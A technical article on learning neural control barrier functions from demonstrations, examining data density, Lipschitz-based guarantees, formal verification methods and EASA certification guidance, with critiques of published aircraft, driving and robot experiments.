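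On ice, the car's position, angle and speeds may be close to the data but lead to a different next state, so the distance to the nearest data point does not reveal the ice. An online estimate of the model's error, like the one in *When World Models Lie*, can detect the change, but only after a prediction has failed. The margin therefore has to be large enough to keep the car safe during the first slip.

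## Have the conditions been met on realistic systems?

Only systems with two state variables have come close to meeting the conditions. For the larger systems below, which include two aircraft, a simulated car and a robot among pedestrians, the published evidence consists of test runs. The conditions are hard to meet, but checking them would take no further runs, because a computer can evaluate h and q at the data points, bound their slopes and measure the gaps in the data.

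### Two aircraft on a collision course

After their planar example, Robey and colleagues studied two aircraft that must stay at least 0.5 units apart. The state has six variables: two position coordinates and a heading for each aircraft. The inputs are each aircraft's speed, between 0.1 and 1, and its turn rate, between −1 and 1.

One safety function was trained on the existing safe controller's 400 runs and another on the browser-game flights, which people steered without a controller's help. Both were networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. A grid search set the margins at γ_safe = 3, γ_unsafe = 0.5 and γ_dyn = 0.05.

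In the tests, the aircraft started on opposite sides of a circle of radius 1, facing each other, and would have collided under the ordinary controller. With either learned function, they avoided collision from every starting position tried. A safety function derived by hand also prevented collisions, and it let the aircraft pass closer to each other. Robey and colleagues do not report checking the theorem's conditions for either network.

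The tests are also narrower than they look because every run starts with the aircraft head-on and 2 units apart. Only the direction of the encounter and the route to the targets vary, so the runs provide little evidence about crossing paths or overtaking.

The geometric safe set S cannot be forward invariant here, although Robey and colleagues conclude that the runs experimentally validate its forward invariance. Two aircraft that face each other exactly 0.5 apart approach at a rate of at least 0.2, because neither can fly slower than 0.1, so they leave S. The runs show only that the aircraft stayed in S from the starting positions tried.

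The unsafe labels also do not fully surround the data. Robey and colleagues drew their unsafe points from states where the aircraft were at most 0.55 apart, and extra safe points from states where they were 1.5 to 2.5 apart. No unsafe labels mark the edge of the data in other directions, such as combinations of headings that no demonstration contained. They rely on their remedy for holes, which works only if the certified set C blocks every path to a collision at every combination of headings, and they do not show that it does.

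### Keeping a lane in CARLA

Lindemann and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests in CARLA, a driving simulator. The state has four variables: the car's speed, the accumulated speed error in its cruise control, its distance from the intended path, and its angle to the path. The cruise control is set to 20 kilometres per hour, and the learned function is used only for steering.

The expert was a conventional steering controller with exact knowledge of the state, and the demonstrations came from a left turn on one course. The network had two layers of 32 and 16 neurons. Both margins on h were 0.05, and the margin on q was 0.01. Lindemann and colleagues had no access to the simulator's equations, so they fitted a model to data and used simulations to estimate its error bounds, Δ_F and Δ_G, as 0.1 each.

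At each moment the car used the smallest steering input that satisfied q ≥ 0. The filter had no other steering controller to correct, so h alone had to keep the car on its path, which is a harder test than most safety filters face.

In the first version, the controller had the car's exact state. Lindemann and colleagues started the car at various distances and angles relative to the path and compared its largest deviation with the expert's. On a second course, which had supplied no training data, one run ended in a collision. This version used no camera, so camera error cannot explain the collision. The theorem rules out a collision if the car starts in C and every premise holds, so either the car started outside C or at least one premise was false. Neither version of the paper identifies which.

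In the second version, an 18-layer image network estimated the distance from the path, while the car still received exact values for the other three variables. The gap to the expert widened, which Lindemann and colleagues found unsurprising because the expert still knew the full state.

All the plotted runs start from a standstill with no accumulated speed error. In the fitted model, steering affects neither speed nor accumulated speed error, so these two variables follow the same curve in every run. The tests therefore cover only a three-dimensional part of the four-dimensional state space.

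### What changed between the preprint and the journal version

The preprint appeared in 2021 and the journal version in 2024. The two report the same collision but use different settings for the camera.

| | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error bound Δ_X | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value used for Lip_B when driving | 1 + ‖u‖ | 0.1 + 0.1‖u‖ |
| Amount subtracted from q for sensor error | 0.1 + 0.1‖u‖ | 0.05 + 0.05‖u‖ |
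| Weights of the training penalties | Chosen by the engineer | Adjusted during training |
| Comparison with a function trained without error bounds | None | The robust function did better |

In the journal version, the bound on camera error is five times larger, but the value used for the Lipschitz constant is ten times smaller, so the allowance for that error is half as large.

Lindemann and colleagues kept the value of 0.1 because it gave the best results in testing. They do not report checking that it is at least as large as the true Lip_B, as the theorem requires. In training they used a different value, computed from gradients, so the q they pushed above its margin in training was not the q that the car used.

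The choice of Δ_X has a similar weakness. Lindemann and colleagues chose 0.5 from a plot of errors on training images taken within 2 metres of the path. Errors were larger farther out, but larger bounds led to infeasible safety functions. The bound therefore partly reflects what training could tolerate, and it does not cover every state.

Lindemann and colleagues write in the preprint that satisfying all the constraints may not be possible in practice, and in the journal version that it is "difficult to satisfy all constraints" in this problem. The journal version's algorithm repeats the training until every condition holds, but in practice they stopped when the car's behaviour was satisfactory.

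### Could denser data have closed the gap?

The condition on q for an uncertain system, derived earlier, is

Lip_Y(ε + Δ_X) ≤ (γ_dyn − Bnd_q)/Lip_q

The journal version has γ_dyn = 0.01 and Δ_X = 0.5. Even with perfectly dense data (ε = 0) and no variation over time (Bnd_q = 0), the condition becomes

Lip_Y × Lip_q ≤ 0.01/0.5 = 0.02

Adding demonstrations cannot relax this limit. With the preprint's Δ_X of 0.1, the limit would be 0.1. The more direct argument that avoids Lip_Y gives the same figure for Lip_B, and 0.02 is only a fifth of the lowest value the car used when driving.

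A limit of 0.02 means that q may change by at most 0.02 for each metre the car moves sideways, which is probably too little. When the car drives parallel to a straight path at a steady speed with its wheels straight, h is constant over time in the model, so q equals h minus the allowances for error. If h falls from 0.05 on the path to −0.05 at 2 metres from it, q falls by about 0.05 per metre, or 2.5 times the limit, unless the allowance for model error shrinks over that distance.

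The proof can use the actual value of q at each demonstration, so it allows a steeper slope where q is well above its margin. At q = 0.05, the limit on the slope would be 0.1. But the condition must hold at every demonstration, including those where q is barely above 0.01, and neither version reports the values of q.

Bends in the road cause a separate problem, even in the version without a camera. The model includes how fast the path turns, which is not part of the state and changes as the car drives. Bnd_q must therefore cover the difference between a straight road and the sharpest bend. At 20 kilometres per hour, a bend with a radius of 20 metres turns at about 0.28 radians per second. If h changes by 0.1 over half a radian of heading error, its slope is 0.2 per radian and Bnd_q is at least 0.056. That is more than five times the margin, so the right side of the condition is negative.

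A steering angle recorded on a straight road may not work on a bend, even if the car's position and angle relative to the path are the same. An engineer could treat the path's rate of turn as a fifth state variable, but the data would then have to cover that variable too.

### Is approximation a good enough answer?

Lindemann and colleagues describe their algorithm as an approximate solution to the theoretical problem. They argue that such approximations are common in machine learning and necessary for learning-based methods to work on realistic systems. They add that the techniques perform well in practice and can outperform the experts, as in their earlier test with a simulated walking robot.

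This is a fair defence of the training method. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a function that fails them may still be safe. The theory also seems to have helped, since the function trained with error bounds did better than the one trained without them.

Good performance is evidence about the runs that someone tried. It supports the learned controller just as test drives support any other controller, and the Lipschitz argument adds nothing to that evidence until someone checks its premises. The runs also don't provide a clean statistical guarantee. The formulas for a holdout test apply to independent runs that played no part in choosing the settings, but Lindemann and colleagues searched over settings until the car behaved well.

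### A re-test on four systems

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) compared their method with that of Lindemann and colleagues on four simulated systems. Besides expert demonstrations, their method requires a controller that performs the task but ignores safety. States that this controller visits and the expert avoids are probably unsafe, so a second network learns to recognise them. This network then labels new simulated runs as training data for h.

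The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, followed by the percentage that reached the goal. For the pendulum, a collision means entering a forbidden set of states. The last column is for a function trained with correct labels.

| System | State variables | Lindemann and colleagues' method | Yang and Sibai's method | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 2 | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
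| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at constant speed | 3 | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

Under the older method, the point robot never collided with anything but seldom reached its goal. An invariance guarantee would not rule this out, because a robot that stands still in a safe place satisfies it.

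Yang and Sibai trace part of the problem to the algorithm that labels the outermost demonstrations unsafe. In the pendulum experiment, the algorithm also labelled states near the origin unsafe, even though the origin is the goal and lies in the middle of the data. This is an example of the weakness of neighbour counts described earlier.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because the new method has a task controller and extra simulated runs to learn from, and its designers may not have found the best settings for the older method. The older method's collision rate also varied widely, by 23 percentage points for the car and 25 for the quadrotor. Still, collision rates near 70% are hard to attribute to chance.

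These rates are consistent with the theorem, which rules out collisions only for runs that start in C, when its conditions hold and the dynamics are exact. Yang and Sibai report no check of those conditions for any of the functions, and they say that training neural safety functions this way gives up correctness guarantees. Checking the conditions might have led to the worst functions being rejected before any test.

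### A robot among pedestrians

The hardware evidence comes from *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (2025), in which Yu, Farrell and colleagues drove a wheeled robot by hand around pedestrians for 40 minutes, with about 15 minutes of successful runs and 25 minutes of deliberate failures. The state's 11 variables describe the robot's position and motion and a pedestrian's recent movements. The safety function is a network with two layers of 256 neurons.

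Most states before a collision have no clear label because nobody knows exactly when the collision became unavoidable. The method labels such a state safe if some input leads to a state with positive h that resembles the training data. The robot applies the same two tests to candidate inputs as it drives. The resemblance test serves a similar purpose to measuring the distance to the nearest demonstration, but it relies on another trained network and gives no guarantee about the gaps in the data.

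The robot succeeded in 28 of 30 runs. A network trained in the standard way, by imposing the barrier condition at every recorded input, succeeded in 14. Yu and colleagues explain that the inputs in manual driving vary widely in caution, so h must satisfy the condition for all of them, although the definition requires only one input that works. Two standard navigation programs succeeded in 24 and 26 runs. The two-run lead over the better program could be due to chance.

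In both failures, pedestrians moved in ways unlike those in the training data. If the 30 runs are independent draws from the conditions of use, two failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 20%, at 95% confidence. Yu and colleagues state that they do not aim to provide a complete safety guarantee.

Two other papers also work with fixed data sets. *V-OCBF* (2025) concerns safety filters learned from offline data, and *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) concerns learning from observation, where demonstrations usually contain no control inputs. Applying the theorem of Robey and colleagues to such demonstrations would require calculating the inputs.

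### Which studies verified their conditions?

Strong and colleagues are the main exception in recent work because their training problem enforces the barrier condition with an allowance for unseen states. Their guarantee still assumes a known Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, and the data-based estimates they cite do not prove that a constant is valid.

| Study and system | State variables | Data | Learned function | Conditions verified | Assumed or not reported |
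|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues, planar system | 2 | Circles and radial paths | 200 random Fourier features | Margins and slopes at the data points | Slopes between the data points |
| Robey and colleagues, aircraft | 6 | 400 simulated runs, or human play | Network, 64 + 64 neurons | None reported | Spacing and slopes; exact dynamics |
| Lindemann and colleagues, CARLA | 4 | Expert controller in a left turn | Network, 32 + 16 neurons | None reported as met | Spacing and slopes; error bounds from samples |
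| Strong and colleagues | 2 | Single time steps | Piecewise linear function | Barrier condition, enforced in training | Lipschitz constant of the dynamics |
| Yang and Sibai, four systems | 2 to 6 | 60 to 150 runs where stated | Networks | None reported | Spacing and slopes; exact dynamics |
| Yu and colleagues, mobile robot | 11 | 40 minutes of driving | Network, 256 + 256 neurons | None reported | Spacing and slopes; robot's dynamics |

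The level-dependent sampling test described earlier also had only two state variables.

### What a check would take

The amount of data explains much of this pattern. The next table gives the largest number of states that the demonstrations can contain, calculated from the published run lengths. The last column gives the smallest possible covering radius for that many points in a cube of side 1.

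| System | State variables | States, at most | Smallest possible ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 2 | 45,000 | 0.003 |
| Car at constant speed | 3 | 20,000 | 0.023 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 18,000 | 0.15 |
| Robot among pedestrians | 11 | about 16,000 | 0.39 |

Real demonstrations follow paths and leave much wider gaps in the data. For the quadrotor, q would have to stay positive within at least 0.15 of each data point, compared with about 0.02 in the planar example.

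The aircraft problem shows how large the shortfall can be. If L_q is 5, which is probably optimistic, the margin of 0.05 permits a covering radius of 0.01. Covering a six-dimensional cube of side 1 would then take at least 190 billion points, or about 480 million states from each of the 400 runs.

Describing the two aircraft by their relative position and relative heading would help far more than longer recordings, because whether they collide depends on these three numbers rather than all six. For separations between 0.5 and 1.5 and all relative headings, a grid with the same covering radius has about 26 million points. A simulator could run the existing safe controller at each point, so this check looks feasible for the aircraft.

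## When does a formal verifier give better grounds than dense data?

A grid check like the one for the aircraft uses the equations of motion and the network's weights only at the grid points, and relies on a Lipschitz constant between them. A formal verifier uses the same equations and weights to calculate a lower bound on the barrier condition q over a region of states. If the bound is zero or positive, the condition holds at every state in the region, including states far from any demonstration.

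A grid with one Lipschitz constant is the coarsest method of this kind because it uses the same L in every cell and direction. Better verifiers compute how q changes within each region.

### Bounding the barrier condition on a box

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the leading method, linear bound propagation, and a program that implements it. Vertovec and colleagues adapt the method to control barrier functions. For one box of states, the calculation has five steps:

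1. Bound h. Each neuron's input has a range over the box, and two straight lines enclose the activation function within that range. For a ReLU neuron whose input z lies between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1) and the lower line can be zero. Substituting these lines layer by layer gives two linear functions of the state, one below h and one above it throughout the box.
2. Bound the gradient of h in the same way, as a product of one matrix per layer.
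3. Bound the dynamics. A Taylor expansion gives a linear function, and a limit on the second derivatives gives its largest error. For the sine of an angle between 0 and 0.2 radians, expanded at 0.1, the error is below 0.001.
4. Multiply the gradient by the dynamics. If a slope p is at least p₀ in the box and a rate r is at least r₀, then (p − p₀)(r − r₀) ≥ 0. So pr ≥ p₀r + r₀p − p₀r₀, which is linear in p and r.
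5. Choose the input and add the lower bound on α(h). Since u enters linearly, the best allowed input is always at an extreme of its range, so the method needs no expert's input.

The result is a linear function that lies below q everywhere in the box. Its minimum is at a corner, so a computer finds it immediately.

The formula that Vertovec and colleagues print for step 5 mishandles negative inputs. Suppose an input u contributes su to q, where s depends on the state. If u is negative, a lower bound on su requires an upper bound on s, but the formula uses the lower bound on s for both extreme inputs. With s between −1 and 1 and u equal to −1 or 1, it gives 1 as a lower bound on the best input's contribution, which is 0 where s = 0. This may be a misprint, but anyone who implements the method from the paper will need to correct it.

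A negative lower bound doesn't prove that q is negative anywhere, because the straight lines may be too loose. The verifier then searches for a state that breaks the condition. If it finds none, it splits the box in two and bounds each half, where the lines fit more tightly. This procedure is called branch and bound, and it ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no verdict. The program that Li and colleagues describe can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

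Just as h must be negative on the layer N around the demonstrations, it must be negative on the outer edge of the region that the verifier covers. Li and colleagues meet this condition by requiring the region to contain all of C. The formula that Vertovec and colleagues check requires h to be negative only at unsafe states. In their cart-and-pole test, only the cart's position makes a state unsafe, so h could be positive where the pole reaches the region's limit of 30 degrees. Also checking that h is negative on the whole edge would rule this out.

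### One box, three ways to bound it

The lane formula is simple enough to do the calculation by hand. With d = 0.9 and a = 2 it is h = 0.9 − y − v²/4. Take α(h) = h and the box where y runs from 0 to 0.6 metres and v from 0 to 1 metre per second. The gradient of h is (−1, −v/2), and under full steering the state moves at the rate (v, −2). So

q = −v + v + h

Linear bounds cancel the first two terms exactly. Since v² is at most v on this box, h is at least 0.9 − y − v/4. This bound is lowest at the corner y = 0.6, v = 1, where it equals 0.05, so one calculation certifies the whole box.

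*Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler combination, which bounds h, the gradient and the motion separately and then assumes the worst of each. Here the worst case sets the term −v to −1 and the term +v to 0, so the bound is −0.95 and the box is undecided. Cutting the box into 20 strips, each 0.05 wide in v, is enough to decide it.

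For the grid, the earlier formula for L_q adds three terms, each equal to 1.118 here, and gives 3.35. At the centre of each cell, q must then be at least 3.35 times the cell's radius. Meeting this condition takes about 640 nearly square cells.

Most of those 640 cells are needed because the computed Lipschitz constant is too large. Since q equals h, its true constant is 1.118, and with that value two cells are enough. The formula for L_q gives a larger value because it bounds each term separately, which ignores the cancellation between terms.

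Linear bounds also improve faster as the boxes shrink. The grid's allowance is proportional to r, while the error of a linear bound on a smooth function is roughly proportional to r². If q is 0.05, L is 2 and the linear bound's error is 2r², the grid needs r = 0.025, while the linear bound allows r = 0.158. With four state variables, the linear bound then needs about 1,600 times fewer boxes. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* uses this effect directly, with Taylor expansions and proven limits on the network's second derivatives.

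### Comparison with exact solvers

In an older approach, the engineer gives the exact formula to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The engineer then uses the solver to search for a state that violates the conditions. If the solver proves that no such state exists, h is valid.

Vertovec and colleagues compared their method with dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear formulas, on the same networks. They used an ordinary desktop computer with a small graphics card.

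| Neurons in hidden layers | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 + 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64 + 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64 + 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timed out |
| 128 + 256 + 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 64 + 64 + 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | No result given |
| 64 + 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | No result given |

Verification time depends more on the number of regions than on the size of the network. The network in the fourth row has 16 times as many weights between its hidden layers as the one in the third, and each region took about 16 times as long. But the last row took the longest, even though its network is small, because it needed 3 million regions. The verifier did most of its splitting where h or q was close to zero. A function that satisfies its conditions by a wide margin therefore takes less time to verify, just as it needs less dense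 data.

The unverified aircraft and driving networks described earlier were no larger than the smallest of these, so their size did not prevent verification. But verifying the driving network would have required proven error bounds for its fitted model, which were missing.

### Using counterexamples as training data

A verifier can also show where more data would help. Counterexample-guided synthesis, the training loop described earlier, adds the violations that the verifier finds to the training data. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) describes a tool that runs this loop with an SMT solver.

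Wang and colleagues use bound propagation instead. Every 20 passes of training, their verifier splits the state space into boxes until each is either certified or too small to split again. The centres of the uncertified boxes become new training points. Some of these points may be false alarms because the bounds are loose, but they still direct training towards states where the margin is small.

The first test was a pendulum with two state variables and a network of 36 neurons. After 200 passes over a fixed set of 100,000 states, the network still had violations on a denser test set. With the counterexamples added to the training data, the verifier certified the network after 240 passes. The whole process took about 20 minutes. The same loop with an SMT solver ran for 89 minutes without producing a valid function, partly because the solver took 1.34 seconds to generate each counterexample,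 compared with 0.004 seconds for bound propagation.

Wang and colleagues also trained a function on a million states using an earlier method without a verifier. Training took half as long, but the barrier condition failed at 13 of a million test points (0.0013%). A million states is very dense for a system with two variables. The violations may reflect imperfect training as much as gaps in the data, but either way a verifier would have found them or failed to certify the function.

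Li and colleagues point out that the counterexample loop often needs a specially chosen starting network and may produce a final network that is hard to verify. They favour training directly on the verifier's bounds. Gradient descent can raise the lower bound on q over a box because that bound varies smoothly enough with the network's weights. For a planar quadrotor, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

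### Training until the loss is a proof

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* trains on whole sets of states instead of individual states, and uses a loss designed so that a value of zero proves the certificate is valid.

The method applies to systems without a control input, or with a controller already built in. With the sign convention used here, it requires h to be negative at every unsafe state, to be zero or positive at every starting state, and to rise wherever it equals zero. The loss adds up the amounts by which the bounds on these conditions fall short. Since each bound covers an entire set, no state can violate a condition once the loss is zero.

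The third condition is the difficult one because the states where h = 0 change whenever the weights change. At each training step, the method splits the state space, discards the parts that cannot contain such a state, and encloses the rest in zonotopes, which are boxes stretched and skewed by a matrix. It then bounds the rate of change of h on each zonotope. Checking only this thin layer around h = 0 saves a lot of computation, but it does not establish the graded condition that a safety filter uses inside C.

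The tests covered 13 systems with two to nine variables, using ten random starting networks for each system. The table gives average times for eight of these systems, and the success rate where it was below 100%. SynNBC is another tool that alternates between training and verification, but it handles only polynomial dynamics.

| System | Variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | SynNBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
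| Three Sets | 2 | 0.5 s | 0.1 s | Failed |
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | Failed |
| Darboux | 2 | 5.2 s | 5.7 s, 90% | Failed |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 1.2 s |
| Peruffo | 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 11.6 s |
| Peruffo | 6 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s, 70% | 6.3 s |
| Peruffo | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s, 80% | 25.6 s |
| Ratschan | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | Failed |

Set-based training succeeded in every run on all 13 systems, while SynNBC solved five. The paper calls FOSSIL "consistently slower", but in its results FOSSIL was faster on four systems, by a factor of 190 in the exponential case.

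The perfect success rate also depends on choosing a suitable network and splitting scheme for each system. In a separate comparison of twelve such combinations on the exponential system, eight never succeeded and the best succeeded in 90% of runs. A loss of zero is a proof, but training is not guaranteed to reach it.

Handling nine variables in about a second is impressive compared with the number of samples a uniform grid needs. But the networks in that comparison had at most ten neurons per layer, and one system with four variables needed only a linear function. The paper finds that difficulty depends more on the dynamics than on the number of variables. Its claim of polynomial complexity applies to one training step with a given number of zonotopes, and in the worst case that number can grow exponentially with the dimension.

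### What the proof takes for granted

A verifier proves a statement about equations, so inexact equations still require the same deductions for the error bounds Δ. The verifier can include those deductions when it bounds q, or treat an unknown disturbance as an extra variable with a known range. Both approaches require a valid range. Wang and colleagues suggest bounding the dynamics with Taylor models "or sampling", but sampling would give an estimate instead of a proof.

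The second limit is the amount of computation. Halving a 12-variable box along every variable produces 4,096 boxes, and halving each of those the same way produces 16.8 million. Branch and bound avoids most of these splits when q is well above zero, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its worst-case computation still grows exponentially with the dimension.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call scalability "the central obstacle" for neural networks that control nonlinear systems. They bound the network and the dynamics in a single calculation over several time steps, which preserves relationships like the cancellation in the lane example. Their method can split either a range of states or the range of a neuron's input, so it can tighten loose bounds inside the network without splitting the state space. They report significant improvements over existing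 verifiers.

Verification is harder still when the input is a camera image. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so splitting the space of images is infeasible. Most combinations of pixels never occur, and no equation describes the ones that do. Kushwaha and Biron identify high-dimensional and partially observable settings as the main barrier to scaling up learned safety and stability functions. An engineer can still verify h on the underlying state and allow for a sensor error Δ_X, but must estimate Δ_X from data.

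### When there are no equations

Data can replace the exact equations if the engineer knows their form. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* assumes that the next state is a weighted sum of known terms with unknown weights. A single recorded trajectory then determines the weights, and an SMT solver can check the safety function against the resulting model.

Suppose the system is known to have the form x⁺ = ax + bx³, and the recorded states are 1, 0.6 and 0.3216. The two steps between them give two equations, whose only solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0.1. These three states are therefore enough to determine the motion from any state, however far away. The data need to vary enough to separate the two terms, but they don't need to be dense.

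All of this depends on the list including every term of the true dynamics. If the true system also contains the term 0.1x(x − 1)(x − 0.6), the recording is the same, because that term is zero at both states from which a step starts. But at x = 3, the model predicts 4.2 and the system moves to 5.64. The paper describes its verification as "entirely from data", but it assumes a complete list of terms and recordings without noise. It cites extensions that allow noise, or missing terms of known maximum size.

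Without a list of terms, the engineer can train a network to model the dynamics and have a verifier bound q for that model. Linear bound propagation works on both this network and h. The engineer must still bound the model's error, and the bound that Knuth and colleagues use, Δ = L_err ε + e, again depends on data density.

The mixed method can need much less data than checking q directly. Suppose the verifier proves that q is at least 0.05 under the model and that the gradient of h has size at most 1. Then Δ may be as large as 0.05. With an error e of at most 0.01 at the data points and L_err = 0.2, the covering radius ε can be 0.2. Checking q at the data points with a margin of 0.05 and L_q = 2 would require a radius of 0.025, which is eight times smaller and takes about 4,096 times as many points in four dimensions. This comparison somewhat overstates the mixed method's advantage, because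 its data must cover the possible inputs as well as the states.

A verifier helps because it handles the steep, complicated function h, whose weights are known, so the data only have to account for the model's errors. But L_err depends on the unknown dynamics, so without physical knowledge it can only be estimated, however rigorous the verifier is.

| Approach | What must be known | What it proves | How the cost grows |
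|---|---|---|---|
| Dense data and a Lipschitz constant | q at the data points; a valid L | The condition holds throughout the covered region | Exponentially with dimension |
| Holdout test | Independent random states and whether each passes | A limit on the violation probability, with stated confidence | With the required probability, not with dimension |
| SMT solver | Equations of motion and network weights | The condition holds throughout the chosen region | Steeply with network size and dimension |
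| Bound propagation with splitting | Equations, or proven bounds on them, and network weights | The same | Moderately with network size; exponentially with dimension at worst |
| Set-based training | Equations, including any controller | No path from the starting states reaches an unsafe state | Depends on the number of sets; training may not converge |
| Verified model with known terms | A complete list of terms; varied, noise-free data | The condition holds throughout the chosen region | Little data; the solver's cost remains |
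| Verified learned model with an error bound | A valid L_err and data on states and inputs | The condition holds wherever the error bound does | Verifier's cost plus data that grow exponentially with dimension, often from a larger ε |

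## What evidence of data coverage do safety rules for aircraft and cars ask for?

In most of Europe, the maker of a learned safety function for aircraft must satisfy the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) before the function can be used in flight. In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024), EASA asks for complete and representative data and for numerical bounds on performance on unseen inputs. A covering radius, a Lipschitz constant or a violation probability can meet parts of these demands, but EASA also accepts weaker evidence.

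The concept paper is not binding. EASA wrote it to prepare manufacturers for later rules and acknowledges in it that current technology may not meet some of the objectives. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that the first proposed rules appeared on 10 November 2025. They cover systems that learn from data and either assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2), according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to each branch of aviation.

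At Level 2, a person must be able to override everything the system does. A filter meant to overrule an unsafe pilot does not fit that description and would probably belong to Level 3, advanced automation. EASA (2026) covers Level 3 only in a proposed third issue of the concept paper, released in June 2026.

EASA also will not initially accept learned components at the two highest assurance levels, which aviation reserves for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Even a flawless proof about h would not lift this restriction. EASA does not yet accept components that keep learning in service, so h must not change after approval.

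### The operational design domain

EASA asks for two descriptions of the conditions in which a system will operate. The operational domain covers the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD) covers the learned part in more detail, with a range for each parameter. For a lane-keeping filter, the ODD might include the car's position and drift, its speed, the sharpness of bends, the grip of the road and the brightness of the camera image.

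Position and drift are state variables, so the data points have to form an ε-net over their ranges. Grip and brightness are not state variables, but they change the car's motion or the sensor's accuracy at a given state, so the error bounds Δ have to cover their ranges.

A list of separate ranges also doesn't match the shape of a certified set, because whether one value is safe can depend on another. In the lane example, an offset of 0.7 metres and a drift of 1 metre per second are each safe alone but not together. EASA allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another, and the lane formula is such a rule.

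The engineer chooses the ODD to suit the machine's purpose, but the covered region D depends on the data. Where the data are too sparse for the proof, the engineer can collect more or remove that part from the ODD. EASA permits an ODD narrower than the operational domain, but the rest of the system must then keep the machine safe in the part left out.

### Complete data

EASA suggests checking that a data set is complete by dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the data points in each. This is the cell check described earlier. If no box is empty, the covering radius is at most one box diagonal.

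The size of the boxes matters, but EASA leaves it to "the granularity required for the associated operating parameter", and none of the completeness methods it describes derives the size from γ/L. Suppose a car has four state variables, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the engineer divides each range into ten. This gives 10,000 boxes with a diagonal of 0.2. If γ/L is 0.05, the diagonal has to be four times smaller, which takes 2.56 million boxes. A data set can therefore cover all 10,000 boxes and still be far too sparse for the proof.

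Another suggested method projects the data onto two or three dimensions and looks for clusters and empty spaces. Such a plot can hide a very large gap. For example, if data with four variables are spread evenly over the surface of a ball, their projection onto a plane is a uniform disc, even though the inside of the ball is empty. The covering radius is then at least the radius of the ball.

EASA acknowledges that this is unsettled and says engineers must assess completeness case by case, with several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement. Its research project, described in the *MLEAP Final Report*, devoted one of three tasks to completeness, representativeness and rare corner cases. For a safety function with a handful of state variables, a measured covering radius would be stronger evidence than any of the methods above. Measuring one is infeasible for camera images, where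 expert judgement may be the best evidence available.

### Representative data

EASA calls data representative if they are independent samples from the right distribution. This is the condition a holdout test requires, but the Lipschitz argument does not depend on it.

The two demands can conflict. If cars spend 0.1% of their time near the edge of the lane, a representative set of 10,000 states contains about ten near the edge, where the barrier condition matters most. EASA wants engineers to address both demands in each of the three data sets (training, tuning and final test). One way to meet both is to sample the edge more heavily and then give those samples less weight when estimating a violation probability.

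For simple parameters, EASA suggests standard statistical tests that compare the data with the expected distribution. Applied to one parameter at a time, these tests can fail to detect that a dangerous combination is missing from the data. For example, the recorded positions and drift speeds may each match their expected distributions even if no recording shows a car near the edge and drifting outward.

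For safety-related applications, EASA asks that the test set share no data point with the training and validation sets. Putting every second frame of a recording in the test set could meet this requirement literally, but neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the test would provide little evidence about new journeys. Keeping all the frames from a journey in the same set avoids this problem.

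### Bounds on performance on unseen inputs

The EASA objective closest to the earlier mathematics is that an applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the gap between the error rate on the training data and the error rate in use. If an error is defined as a negative q, the error rate in use is the violation probability.

EASA gives an example based on the VC dimension v, the measure of a function class's flexibility introduced earlier. With N samples and confidence 1 − β, the gap is below

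√((v ln(2N/v) + ln(1/β))/N)

For v = 200 and β = 10⁻⁶, 100,000 samples limit the gap only to about 0.12. Limiting it to 0.001 takes about 3.5 billion samples. The VC formula used earlier requires fewer samples for the same limit, 10.7 million, because it applies only when every sample passes.

EASA first studied the problem with Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops autonomous flight. EASA concludes from their 2020 report that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of training data. Their second report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), develops the approach further. In the meantime, EASA points applicants to the holdout method, which computes bounds from a large separate test set. With this method, 13,816 independent samples without a violation give the same limit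 of 0.001.

EASA also warns that changing a model after its final test may invalidate the test set, which matches the rule for holdout tests.

### Where a proof would count

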